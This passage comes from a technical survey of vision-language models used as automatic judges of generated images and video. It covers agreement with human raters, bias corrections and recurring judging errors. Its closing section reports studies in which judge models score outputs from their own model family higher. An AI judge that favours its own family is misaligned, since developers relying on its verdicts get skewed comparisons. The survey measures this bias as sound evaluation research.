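Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes second on two templates and last on the third, while Imagen comes last on two and second on the third. Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. SDXL has the highest average on all three templates, for example, but Wiles and colleagues found in significance tests that it and Muse performed similarly. Comparing the models only on prompts where raters agreed with one another removed some of the conflicts, but those prompts were fewer and possibly easier.

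DSG's trouble with prompts that exclude something can make human labels wrong too. For one prompt that ruled out cars, raters who judged the overall match or went word by word gave three of the four images a perfect score. The same three images scored only 0.5 when raters answered DSG's questions, which asked whether there were cars. A judge that answered the same questions would have agreed with those raters while also marking down correct images.

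In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash reached a Spearman's rho of 0.87 with human labels on 500 images, one of the highest correlations reported for a recent judge. But the raters had the same checklist, rubric and score descriptions as the judge, so, as with V-Score, their agreement can't show whether the checklist is complete.

The choice of template also affects which automatic measure looks best. On the same 1,000 prompts, TIFA matched people's overall scores better than PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP, with a rank correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.27. But PyramidCLIP was better at predicting which of two images people preferred. It was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for TIFA. TIFA's score is the fraction of a few questions answered correctly, so it may often have given both images the same score.

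### Agreement on outputs and agreement on rankings

A judge can rank generators well but single outputs badly, because random errors average out across many outputs. WORLDJEN (Inbasekar et al., May 2026) is an example. Six generators each made one video for each of the same 50 prompts, giving 15 pairs per prompt and 750 in all. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes for the better video in a pair. They didn't know which generator had made each video and couldn't declare a tie.

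Annotators who voted on the same pair agreed 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.273. One annotator voted on all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement between annotators therefore probably comes from different standards rather than carelessness.

To turn the votes into a ranking, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each generator i a strength pᵢ, so that the chance of i beating j is:

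P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An algorithm finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. The researchers then converted the strengths to ratings:

rating = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(pᵢ / geometric mean of all strengths)

On this scale, a generator that leads another by D points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons. A lead of 100 points means winning 64%, and 400 points means 91%. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each video separately, and the video with the higher average score won the comparison.

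| Generator | Human votes | Judge, first run | Judge, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1614 | 1652 | 1640 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 1572 | 1628 | 1596 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 1518 | 1509 | 1520 |
| LTX-2 | 1479 | 1504 | 1439 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 1462 | 1433 | 1468 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1355 | 1274 | 1337 |

In the first run, the judge's order matched the human order exactly. Six generators can be arranged in 720 ways, so a random order would match with a probability of about 0.0014, which makes guessing an unlikely explanation. But the task was easier than that probability suggests, because the human ratings form three tiers, with two generators at the top, three in the middle and one at the bottom. A judge that could identify the tiers but guessed within them would match the whole order one time in 12, since the top two can be ordered in two ways and the middle three in six.

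Inbasekar and colleagues interpret the perfect correlation as agreement on the tiers. Their second run supports this reading, because LTX-2 and Hunyuan swapped places while the tiers stayed the same. Another judge, the open model Gemma 4, also reproduced the tiers but ordered the generators differently within them, and its rank correlation with human raters was 0.771.

The judge was much less informative about single comparisons. A weighted combination of its scores, fitted to the votes on 30 prompts, correctly predicted 62.6% of the votes on the other 20. Given how often the annotators agreed, someone who knew the majority preference on every pair would correctly predict between about 67% and 79% of single votes, depending on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. The judge can therefore support the claim that Veo makes better videos than Wan 2.1, but it is not very reliable for choosing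 between two clips.

Three annotators, one of them a co-author, cast 83% of the votes behind the human ranking. They voted on which video was better, not on which met more requirements, so the matching rankings don't show that the judge can detect an unmet requirement.

### Which way the errors go

*Neural Rendering Compiler* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks requirements directly. It presents a system that rewrites requests to suit a particular video generator's strengths, and tests it on 380 tasks with 1,617 requirements. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, receives 8, 12 or 24 frames and answers one to three checks per requirement with "yes", "no" or "unclear".

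A requirement passes only if every check gets a "yes", and it fails if any check gets a "no". If no check gets a "no" but at least one is unclear or unanswered, the requirement is unclear, and the score counts it as unmet. About 2.3% of the answers to individual checks were "unclear".

To audit the judge, people labelled requirements in 154 videos without seeing its verdicts. Where both gave a definite answer, they agreed on 255 of 286 requirements (89.2%). The judge rejected 23 requirements that people accepted and accepted 8 that people rejected. It was too strict overall, passing 15 fewer of these requirements than people did, so its pass rate was about 5 percentage points lower.

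Counting unclear requirements as unmet makes the score even stricter, but the audit excludes them, so we can't tell from it how much stricter. If the judge marked an event as unclear because it happened between the frames it was given, and people watching the whole video could see the event, the score would contain a false fail that isn't among the 23.

The audit gives error counts but not error rates, because it doesn't report how many of the 286 requirements people accepted. Two hypothetical splits between accepted and rejected requirements show why this matters.

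| | People accept 190 | People accept 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted requirements that the judge fails | 23 of 190 (12%) | 23 of 270 (9%) |
| Share of rejected requirements that the judge passes | 8 of 96 (8%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.29 |

Raw agreement is 89.2% in both columns, but in the second column the judge misses half of all failures. The split in the first column is closer to the success rates in the main experiment, where the generator MiniMax H3 met 66.5% of requirements on its own. The system raised this to 69.3%, a 2.8-point gain that is smaller than the judge's 5-point bias.

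The gain could still be real if the bias affected both versions equally. But the system sometimes gives the generator a reference image or a rough animation to follow, which changes how the videos look. The audit doesn't report separate error rates for the two versions. Zhu and colleagues describe the audit as preliminary. It covers one generator and one set of human labels, and they didn't keep the settings of the judge they audited.

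### Correcting a success rate

When the error rates are known, a developer can remove the bias from a reported success rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If a generator's true success rate is 30%, the judge reports:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

For a generator with a true rate of 60%, the judge's estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62, which is 2 points too high. Its estimate for the weaker generator, with a true rate of 30%, is 11 points too high, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 21.

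Let s be the share of good outputs that the judge passes, f the share of bad outputs that it passes, and r the rate that it reports. If θ is the true success rate, then r = sθ + f(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives:

θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the two generators, (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.30 and (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.60. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automatic judges and supplies code that also calculates a confidence interval.

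When s and f are equal, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts can't distinguish them and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes that the difference isn't zero when it derives the estimator's statistical properties. A small difference magnifies errors in the reported rate. An error of one point becomes 1.4 points after correction when s − f = 0.7, but 10 points when s − f = 0.1.

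The error rates are also estimates. If the 20% comes from the judge passing 10 of 50 bad outputs, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 31%. The corrected rate for the stronger generator would then lie between about 53% and 65%. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% is a sign that the error rate estimates are too rough or don't apply to the outputs being judged.

### When errors differ between generators

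Suppose a judge flags a fixed share of faulty outputs, whichever generator made them, and a smaller fixed share of faultless outputs. The judge's reported fault rates then rank the generators correctly, even without correcting for its errors. The ranking can be wrong if one generator's faults are harder to detect.

Suppose generator A has a true success rate of 40%, and the judge passes 90% of its good outputs and 20% of its bad ones. Generator B succeeds only 30% of the time, but its mistakes are subtle, so the judge passes 40% of its bad outputs along with 90% of its good ones. The judge's overall pass rates are then 48% for A and 55% for B. If the developer measures the judge's error rates on A alone and uses them to correct both figures, the results are 40% for A and 50% for B. The correction increases B's apparent lead from 7 to 10 percentage points, even though A is the better generator.

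An image judge can agree with people more closely on one generator's images than on another's. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators could draw scenes in which a law of nature had changed. Two annotators rated 500 images from Google's Nano Banana Pro and 500 from the open model FLUX.2-dev, without knowing which model made each image or seeing the automatic scores. The kappa between Gemini 3 Pro, acting as a judge, and the human ratings was 0.835 on the Nano Banana Pro images, close to the 0.85 between the two annotators, but only 0.584 on the FLUX images. Another judge, Qwen3-VL, agreed with people about equally well on both sets.

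Checking Gemini only on Nano Banana Pro's images would have overstated its agreement with human raters, because kappa was lower for FLUX. The lower kappa doesn't show whether Gemini judged FLUX's images too harshly or too leniently. Lei and colleagues report scores from both judges, so readers can see where a result depends on the choice of judge.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real reversal when language models judged written answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an s − f of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with shared error rates, one of the biology comparisons favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

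Fiedler recommends estimating s − f separately for each model before sharing any correction. Another method, PPI++, avoids shared error rates altogether. It starts from the human pass rate on a labelled sample of one generator's outputs, then adjusts it using the judge's verdicts:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

PPI++ chooses λ to reduce random error, and sets it near zero when the judge adds little information. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge was poor. However, it needs human labels for every generator, which reduces the savings from using a judge.

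### Easy and hard samples

How often a judge agrees with people can depend heavily on what it has to distinguish. In their 2023 study of GPT-4V, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to choose the better of two captions for a photograph, one of which contained a deliberate error. It agreed with people 95% of the time. When it had to choose the better of two generated images, it agreed with people on only 52.85% of 70 pairs. Because ties were possible, random choices would have agreed 33% of the time.

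People also found the images harder to judge, and an expert sometimes needed several minutes to find the better of two. When the order of the two images was swapped, GPT-4V gave a consistent answer on 51.5% of pairs, compared with 92% for captions.

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, argued that new measures had looked good partly because researchers tested them on images that were easy to tell apart. Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, has 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 images sorted by number of errors. For "a boy in a green shirt poses with some fruit", one group of images has no fruit, another has a blue shirt, and a third has both errors. People may disagree about whether the missing fruit or the wrong shirt is worse, but an image with both errors is worse than an image with only one. The benchmark therefore compares scores only along sequences in which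 each step adds errors to those already present.

The table gives the average rank correlation between scores and correctness. The last column covers errors that generators made on their own, rather than errors the researchers planned.

| Measure | All images | Generators' own errors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.714 | 0.693 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 0.779 | 0.695 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 0.796 | 0.730 |
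| *VIEScore* with LLaVA-1.5 | 0.378 | 0.332 |

CLIPScore nearly matched question-based judges on the generators' own errors, although those judges needed about a million times more computation. *VIEScore* did much worse, but it ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, so we can infer little from its result about how well the same instructions would work with a stronger VLM.

Saxon and colleagues also measured how well each score separated images with different numbers of errors, and CLIPScore did better than every VLM measure on the generators' own errors. This result is less convincing because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic they used ignores which group scores higher, and when each group contains one image, it equals 1 whenever the two scores differ. That favours CLIPScore, which almost never gives two images the same score, over checklists, which often do. Saxon and colleagues point out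 that the ordering test has the opposite bias, because it penalises small score differences between images with the same number of errors.

VLM judges show a clearer advantage in later work with stronger models. When Wiles and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 and PaLI with Gemini Flash in their question-based measure, its accuracy at predicting which of two images people chose rose from 62.1% to 72.2%. CLIP's accuracy on the same prompts was 54.4%. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the rank correlation between a VLM's ratings and people's ratings of how well images matched their prompts was 0.70, similar to the correlation between people.

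Agreement with human raters depends on the model and the task. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four open VLMs with the same 2,400 human labels, and kappa ranged from 0.47 for LLaVA-Critic-R1 to 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The *ImagenWorld* judge was too lenient on visible defects such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, agreement was strongest on prompts about objects and weaker on prompts that required text in the image. The overall correlation of 0.87 therefore overstates agreement for a developer whose users mostly ask for images with text, such as posters.

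### Running the same judge again

An agreement figure describes one run of one judge and can change when the evaluation is repeated. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of whether image generators apply knowledge about the world, repeated its evaluation with the same settings. Kappa with human labels fell from 0.82 to 0.74 on individual checks and from 0.76 to 0.66 on whole cases, which pass only if every required check passes. Across this rerun and the alternative judges in the study, raw agreement was 91% to 92% on checks but 83% to 85% on whole cases, because an error on a single check can change the result for the whole case.

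The route a developer uses to access a judge model can also affect its verdicts. Zhu and colleagues evaluated 171 requirements through two access routes to the same model. The verdicts agreed on 93.0% of the requirements, and the success rate differed by 1.7 points, more than the 1.2 points that H3 gained from their text rewriting alone. They therefore compared each method only with a baseline judged through the same route.

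Running a judge repeatedly can reveal unstable scores, but it can't establish accuracy because the judge may make the same error every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar objection to reliability statistics borrowed from educational testing. One of these, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a test vary together. Without human labels, such statistics describe the outputs and the checklist rather than the judge.

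Generators also change, so agreement with human raters measured on last year's images may not hold for this year's. Kamath and colleagues built *GenEval 2* after the older GenEval's judgments had drifted from human ones.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

A fixed threshold, such as a kappa of 0.8, doesn't account for how much people disagree on the task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that uses a modest number of labelled examples to assess whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects.

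*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a fixed number of human labels for each. It then replaces one label per item with the judge's and compares agreement within this mixed panel to agreement within the all-human panel. The test supports using the judge if the mixed panel's agreement isn't meaningfully lower. About 100 items were often enough in the researchers' evaluations.

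A developer of image or video generators can easily repeat this test whenever the judge or a generator changes. But any fault in the labels also affects the result. If every rater answers a badly written question about cars, a judge that answers it the same way will pass. The test also evaluates the judge as one member of a panel, and a developer who replaces the whole panel with a single model loses the disagreements that would have revealed the doubtful cases.

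## Recurring errors of visual judges

Agreement with human raters measures how often a judge is wrong but not why, and different causes need different fixes. If a judge can't read a sign, a larger image may help. If it reads the sign correctly but ignores a spelling mistake when grading, the developer should change the instructions or the scoring rule.

A judge can miss the evidence, detect it but weigh it wrongly, or let something irrelevant affect the verdict. The table gives an example of each error and a test that identifies it.

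| Error | Example | Test | Result that identifies the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | A shop sign should read "COFFEE" but reads "COEFEE", and the judge passes it | Hide the prompt and ask the judge to spell the sign | The judge spells "COFFEE" |
| Wrong weight | The judge passes the same sign | Ask the same question | The judge spells "COEFEE" |
| Irrelevant influence | A prompt asks for an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch behind it. The judge prefers a cat with the wrong number of branches to a cockroach with one | Replace the cockroach with a cat and change nothing else | The judge now prefers the image with one branch |

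The misspelt sign comes from *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), and the pond from *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026). The spelling test directs the judge's attention to the sign, so a correct answer shows that the judge can read the sign but doesn't show that it read the sign while grading.

### Counting familiar things

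Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made pictures of 91 animals with one leg too many and asked five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs. The models counted correctly for 1% of the three-legged birds and 2.5% of the five-legged mammals. Across the full test, which also covered altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns, average accuracy was 17%, and about 76% of the answers gave the usual number. On a smaller set of unaltered pictures, every model counted correctly.

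Changing the resolution made little difference, so small image size doesn't explain these errors. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. The models seem to recognise a dog and answer that it has four legs without counting them.

It's hard to tell whether the models miss the evidence or give it the wrong weight. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5-VL models, which scored 0% on the altered animals but almost perfectly on a companion set of animal-counting questions that the researchers label unbiased. *CounterCount* (2026) found that the models it tested contained some of the information needed for the correct count even when they answered wrongly. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the animal's appearance must be enough to prompt the usual answer.

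Image generators do sometimes draw extra fingers and legs, and a judge has to detect them. These pictures are therefore a relevant test, even though they deliberately contradict what the models learned in training and most prompts ask for ordinary things. A developer can check a doubtful count by masking everything except the animal and asking the model again.

### Positions, style and anatomy

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (AAAI 2026), Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson compared a human evaluator with models from 2024. They built simple tests with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered 3D human bodies, half with abnormally bent joints. For position, they paired pictures of two household objects with a prompt that described the objects' relative position correctly or incorrectly. The third test asked whether a picture matched a named style. Random guessing would be right about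 half the time.

| Test | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Position | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Style | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |

Training a small model on examples closed most of the gap on position and all of it on style, but helped little with anatomy. The general-purpose models often marked natural but energetic poses, such as running or kicking a ball, as impossible. A judge with this weakness would reject many correct sports pictures.

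The researchers then asked the models to write down the joint angles before deciding. The angles were reasonable, but accuracy stayed at 46% for Gemini and GPT and 54% for Claude. They conclude that the models can perceive the angles but can't work out what they imply, which would make this an error of weight. That conclusion depends on how accurate the angles were, because an estimate can look reasonable and still be too rough to distinguish a bent knee from a broken one.

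Parthasarathy and colleagues also had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of generated images on six attributes and overall quality. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs best on whether the required objects were present, with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, and worst on style, at 0.34. Only one person rated each pair, so the study can't show how closely two people would have agreed.

People's overall ratings depended on every attribute except whether the required objects were present, which heavily influenced Claude's ratings. This is a fault in a measure of human taste, but it may be an advantage for a developer checking requirements, since a missing object is usually a failure however good the picture looks.

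### Defects in generated video

*VF-EVAL* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 VLMs on videos from generators such as Pika, Kling and Gen-3. Its 9,740 questions cover four tasks: comparing a video with its prompt, detecting whether it contains an error, identifying the error, and answering questions about its content.

The models often overlooked blur, wind direction and camera shake. They also relied on assumptions. For example, Song and colleagues warn that a model judging a video of two baseballs on a table-tennis table may count one ball because table tennis uses one. Some brief defects may have fallen between the frames the models received, but that wouldn't explain miscounting balls that stay in view.

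The results on physics and common sense help show whether a judge missed the evidence of an error or saw it but weighed it wrongly, because the benchmark has yes/no questions about whether a video contains such an error and multiple-choice questions about which error it contains.

| Question about physics or common sense | People | GPT-4.1 | InternVL3-38B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the video contain an error? | 84.2% | 24.0% | 5.0% | 50% |
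| Which error does it contain? | 78.3% | 49.6% | 53.9% | 25% |

When asked a general question, InternVL3-38B, an open model, almost always answered that nothing was wrong. When the question presupposed an error, it picked the right description more than half the time. This suggests that the model had some evidence of the errors but didn't use it to answer the general question. However, Song and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of some questions may give clues to the correct answer, so a model could sometimes choose correctly without having seen the defect.

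A video judge should get both a general question about errors and specific ones, such as whether a ball moves before anyone hits it.

### Inserted errors that leave the score unchanged

Khan and colleagues built a benchmark called FOCUS to measure how often judges overlook known errors. They used Gemini 3 Pro Image to generate good images for 750 prompts, then edited errors, such as a wrong colour or a shadow pointing towards the light, into copies of them. Human reviewers checked the edits. The final set has 1,844 images with a subtle but meaningful error and 519 with a change that shouldn't affect the score. A separate set contains 1,253 errors in written answers to questions about images.

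The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table gives the range of undetected errors across the four. For a single score, "undetected" means the error didn't change the score. In a comparison, it means the judge didn't choose the original as better. With a reference, it means the judge gave the faulty output full marks.

| Protocol | Errors undetected in generated images | Errors undetected in written answers |
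|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain instructions | 46–55% | 32–44% |
| Single score, separate criteria | 33–47% | 25–33% |
| Comparison, plain instructions | 32–36% | 13–23% |
| Comparison, separate criteria | 18–26% | 12–16% |
| Score with a correct reference | 22–30% | 15–22% |

The judges missed more errors in generated images than in written answers under every protocol. Among the images, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect, and incoherent scenes the easiest. Text errors were especially hard to detect when the judge had a reference image.

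These figures may overstate how often judges miss errors in ordinary use, because the reviewers discarded errors that were too obvious. But results on the harmless edits suggest that the judges detected fewer errors than the table shows. With plain instructions, Gemini's score changed for 54% of the faulty images but also for 45% of the harmless edits, so many of the changes counted as detections may have had nothing to do with the error.

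The same problem affects the apparent benefit of separate criteria. When the four judges scored several criteria, the share of faulty images whose score changed rose by 8 to 20 percentage points. The share of harmless edits whose score changed rose by nearly as much, within two points for each judge. A judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one of them. Khan and colleagues count changes in either direction, so scores for faulty images may still have mostly fallen while scores for harmless edits moved both ways. A developer who repeats this test should count only falls and score the original image twice to see how often its score changes without an edit.

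Judges have a similar weakness when comparing images. With separate criteria, they treated an original and a harmless edit as equal in only 11–19% of cases, so a judge's preference between two similar images is weak evidence that one is better.

FOCUS also provides some evidence about why judges miss errors. With plain instructions, Gemini missed 46% of the image errors when scoring and 32% when comparing. Some errors that didn't change its score must therefore have been visible enough to affect a comparison, although Gemini probably made some of the correct choices by luck.

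Khan and colleagues also used another model to search the Gemini judge's explanations for errors that its scores didn't reflect. They found some, mostly for single scores, but counting these as detected improved the results only slightly. On these images, the judge therefore seems to miss errors more often than it gives them the wrong weight, unless it noticed errors and left them out of its explanations.

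More reasoning didn't reliably help. When the judge gave each image a single score, a medium reasoning setting worked better than a high one. Replacing the original reference with a less similar correct image for the same prompt reduced Gemini's undetected errors from 22% to 16% and Qwen's from 28% to 17%. The original reference looked almost identical to the faulty image, which may have made the judges too likely to treat the two as a match.

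Khan and colleagues recommend comparing outputs on separate criteria, testing the judge on the developer's own task, and having humans review cases where physics or fine detail matters. The comparisons still need a tie option, and the judge has to use it. A developer can check this by including pairs with only harmless differences.

### Familiar-looking images

The cockroach beside the pond shows how an irrelevant feature can affect a verdict. Roy and colleagues made thousands of similar image pairs. In each pair, one image meets the prompt but shows an unusual example of the category, such as a penguin for "bird". The other shows a typical example, such as a robin, but gets one detail of the scene wrong. They also tested household objects, vehicles and pictures of people that contradict or match social stereotypes.

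In a sample of 900 pairs, most human raters chose the correct image in 91% of the pairs showing animals, 86% of those showing people and 82% of those showing objects. GPT-5 scored the correct image higher in 56%, 51% and 54% of pairs, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B did so in only 27%, 38% and 32%. The correct and incorrect images scored almost the same on two automatic measures of image quality, so differences in quality probably don't explain the result.

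However, Roy and colleagues count a tie as a failure. A judge that gives both images 9 out of 10 has missed the wrong detail, but it hasn't preferred the typical animal. The low scores therefore reflect missed details and a coarse scale as well as a preference for familiar images. Replacing the cockroach with a cat, as in the table of tests, would help separate these causes. If the judge still can't tell one branch from several after that change, familiarity isn't the problem.

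More generally, changes to an image that have nothing to do with a requirement can raise its score.

### Judges that ignore an input

A judge can also reach a verdict without using all of its inputs. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 VLMs on 1,804 samples covering nine types of bias. Each sample has a question, an image and a written answer, which the judge scores from 1 to 10. The researchers change one or more inputs and see how the score responds:

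- Three changes remove the image, the question or both.
- Two replace the image or the question with an unrelated one.
- Four add redundant or irrelevant material, or alter the image without changing its meaning.

The first five changes should lower the score. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, the benchmark measures the drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

deviation = max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

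If a judge gives an answer 9 with its image and 3 with a black square in the image's place, the deviation is 6/8, or 0.75. If it still gives 9 with the black square, the deviation is 0.

Replacing the question with an unrelated one produced an average deviation of 0.98, so nearly every judge detected the change. Replacing the image with an unrelated one produced an average of 0.52, and replacing it with a black one produced only 0.29. In this last case, Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.91 and GPT-5.1 only 0.19, which means that GPT-5.1 often gave high scores to answers even when the image was black.

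Scores were steadier under the four harmless changes, where average stability ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three models that were allowed to decline, since an answer about a missing image arguably can't be scored fairly. The models declined in 7% to 26% of cases, and excluding those cases changed the overall results little. Telling the models to inspect each input separately and then combine their findings raised the overall reliability of all three. Qwen3-VL improved the most, from 0.66 to 0.73.

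None of the benchmark's tasks concerns generated images. The judge always grades text, and a fluent answer can look convincing even if the judge ignores the picture. When the output is an image, the judge has no text answer to rely on, so the picture may be harder to ignore. The findings probably apply more directly to image editing, where a judge could grade the result without properly comparing it with the source image.

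The method generalizes better than the figures. A developer can send the judge a prompt with a black image, then the same prompt with an image made for another prompt. Nearly every check should fail in both cases, and if many pass, the judge is relying on the prompt rather than the image.

### Yes-bias and leniency

A yes-bias, which is a tendency to answer yes without evidence, is different from being unable to tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose two judges each check 100 images that meet a requirement and 100 that don't.

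| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images that get a "yes" | 95 | 75 |
| Incorrect images that get a "yes" | 45 | 25 |
| Average accuracy on the two groups | 75% | 75% |

Both judges are equally accurate on average, but judge A produces many more false passes. If A's answers come with probabilities, the developer can raise the pass mark to reduce false passes, but this produces more false fails and doesn't improve the judge's perception.

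A wrong "yes" can come from a judge's prior knowledge as well as from a yes-bias. Vo and colleagues also asked whether altered animals had their usual number of legs, and the models often got this wrong too. If a judge says yes when asked whether a five-legged dog has four legs, the developer can then ask whether it has five. A yes to both questions indicates a yes-bias, while a yes followed by a no suggests that the judge is relying on what it knows about dogs.

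In *VF-EVAL*, the correct answer to every yes/no question about errors is "yes", so a judge biased toward "yes" would score nearly 100%. Most of the models did worse than guessing because they kept answering "no". They tended to treat videos as normal, a form of leniency that would produce too many yeses if the question were "Is the motion natural?" *VF-EVAL* can't measure how often the models would wrongly report an error in a faultless video, because none of these questions has "no" as the correct answer.

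*The Single-File Test* (2026) found similar leniency when Gemini judged recordings of web pages that language models had coded. Gemini gave higher average scores than the human evaluator, especially for whether the pages worked. The study had only one human evaluator, so the difference may partly reflect that person's standards.

Some judges are too strict rather than too lenient, as GPT-6.1 Sol was when it checked videos against requirements in a study by Zhu, Xu and colleagues. Before correcting for bias, developers should measure its direction in their own judge, using questions whose correct answers are split roughly evenly between the two options.

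### Scores bunched near the top

A judge can detect a fault and still give the same score if the scale is too coarse. If a misspelt word should lower a poster's score from 4.9 to 4.6 on a five-point scale, a judge that gives only whole numbers scores both versions 5.

The evidence that visual judges bunch their scores is mostly indirect. The unchanged scores in FOCUS are consistent with bunching, but judges that failed to detect the errors would also give unchanged scores. Qwen3-Omni gave generated videos high average scores for synchronisation, which shows leniency but not how closely the individual scores were grouped.

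*MM-JudgeBias* offers clearer evidence, though only for judges of written answers. The variance of scores between samples averaged 6.1 across the models but was only 2.6 for LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained to be a judge. It also had some of the best results for stability under harmless changes. A judge that gives everything nearly the same score will look stable for that reason alone, so Lee and colleagues report the variance alongside the stability results.

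Bunched scores can still rank images correctly if they are fine-grained, such as probabilities. A judge that gives good images 4.8 and bad ones 4.6, for example, can rank them perfectly. Bunching is a problem for whole-number scores because a tie contains no information about order. Developers can check for bunching by plotting the judge's scores for images that people have already sorted by quality. If most of the images get a 5, asking the judge to compare images or work through a list of specific checks will usually be more informative.

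### Order effects and repeated runs

When a judge compares outputs, their order can affect its verdict, as happened when Seo's smaller judge and GPT-4V compared generated images. Lee and colleagues found that newer VLMs still varied widely in how much order affected them, but tested them only on written answers.

Position bias can make one of two equally good generators appear better. Suppose the judge identifies the better image in 60% of pairs and picks the first image in the other 40%. If generator A always comes first, it wins half of the 60% and all of the 40%, or 70% in total. Showing each pair in both orders brings A's share back to 50%.

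Swapping removes the advantage but not the lost information. If A makes the better image in 70% of the pairs that the judge can distinguish, its average win rate over both orders is:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62

A's lead therefore looks smaller than it is. Counting inconsistent pairs as ties shows how often the judge did not consistently favor either output. Stronger models, such as Seo's larger judge, also reduce the problem, but developers still have to test for it.

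A judge can score the same input differently from run to run. In *MM-JudgeBias*, the variance between three runs averaged 0.8 on the ten-point scale, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the variation is independent from run to run, averaging four runs halves the standard deviation to about 0.45 points. These figures also come from written answers. For generated video, WORLDJEN's individual scores varied much more between runs than its overall average did, and KeyFrame-Compass's averages barely changed.

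Critics of repeated scoring point out that a judge can be consistent but inaccurate. When Lee and colleagues blacked out the image, LLaVA-Critic-72B deducted only 15% of the points it could have. Its scores were practically identical on every run, so averaging more runs wouldn't have corrected the error.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may favour outputs from its own model or from related models by the same developer. The strongest evidence comes from judging text. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, analysed 1.29 million scores that VLMs gave to image captions from 12 models. After separating preference from caption quality, they found that the models tended to favour their own captions and that related models in some families favoured one another's.

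The bias varies between judges. Among models judging text, *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none of it in two weaker Claude models, and the opposite tendency in Llama 3 8B.

A judge that prefers its own family's outputs may simply be right that they are better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) allows for this with human labels and six unrelated control judges:

self-preference = (judge's preference − human preference) − (control judges' preference − human preference)

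Each preference is for the related model's text over another model's. If everyone judges the same comparisons, the human term cancels out, leaving the difference between the judge and the controls. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 percentage points but undervalued those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0.

In *EduIllustrate* (2026), models judge illustrated explanations of school problems, which is closer to visual judging. On the same 20 problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored its own explanations 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 scored them, and GPT-5 scored its own 20.6 points higher than Gemini scored them. The researchers conclude that Gemini's self-preference is smaller and use Gemini as their main judge.

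The figures have another explanation. Suppose both judges favour themselves by s points and GPT-5 is more lenient with everyone by l points. Then s − l = 9.2 and s + l = 20.6, which gives s = 14.9 and l = 5.7. The difference between the judges would then come from GPT-5's leniency. Scores from a third judge, or from people, could help decide between the two explanations.

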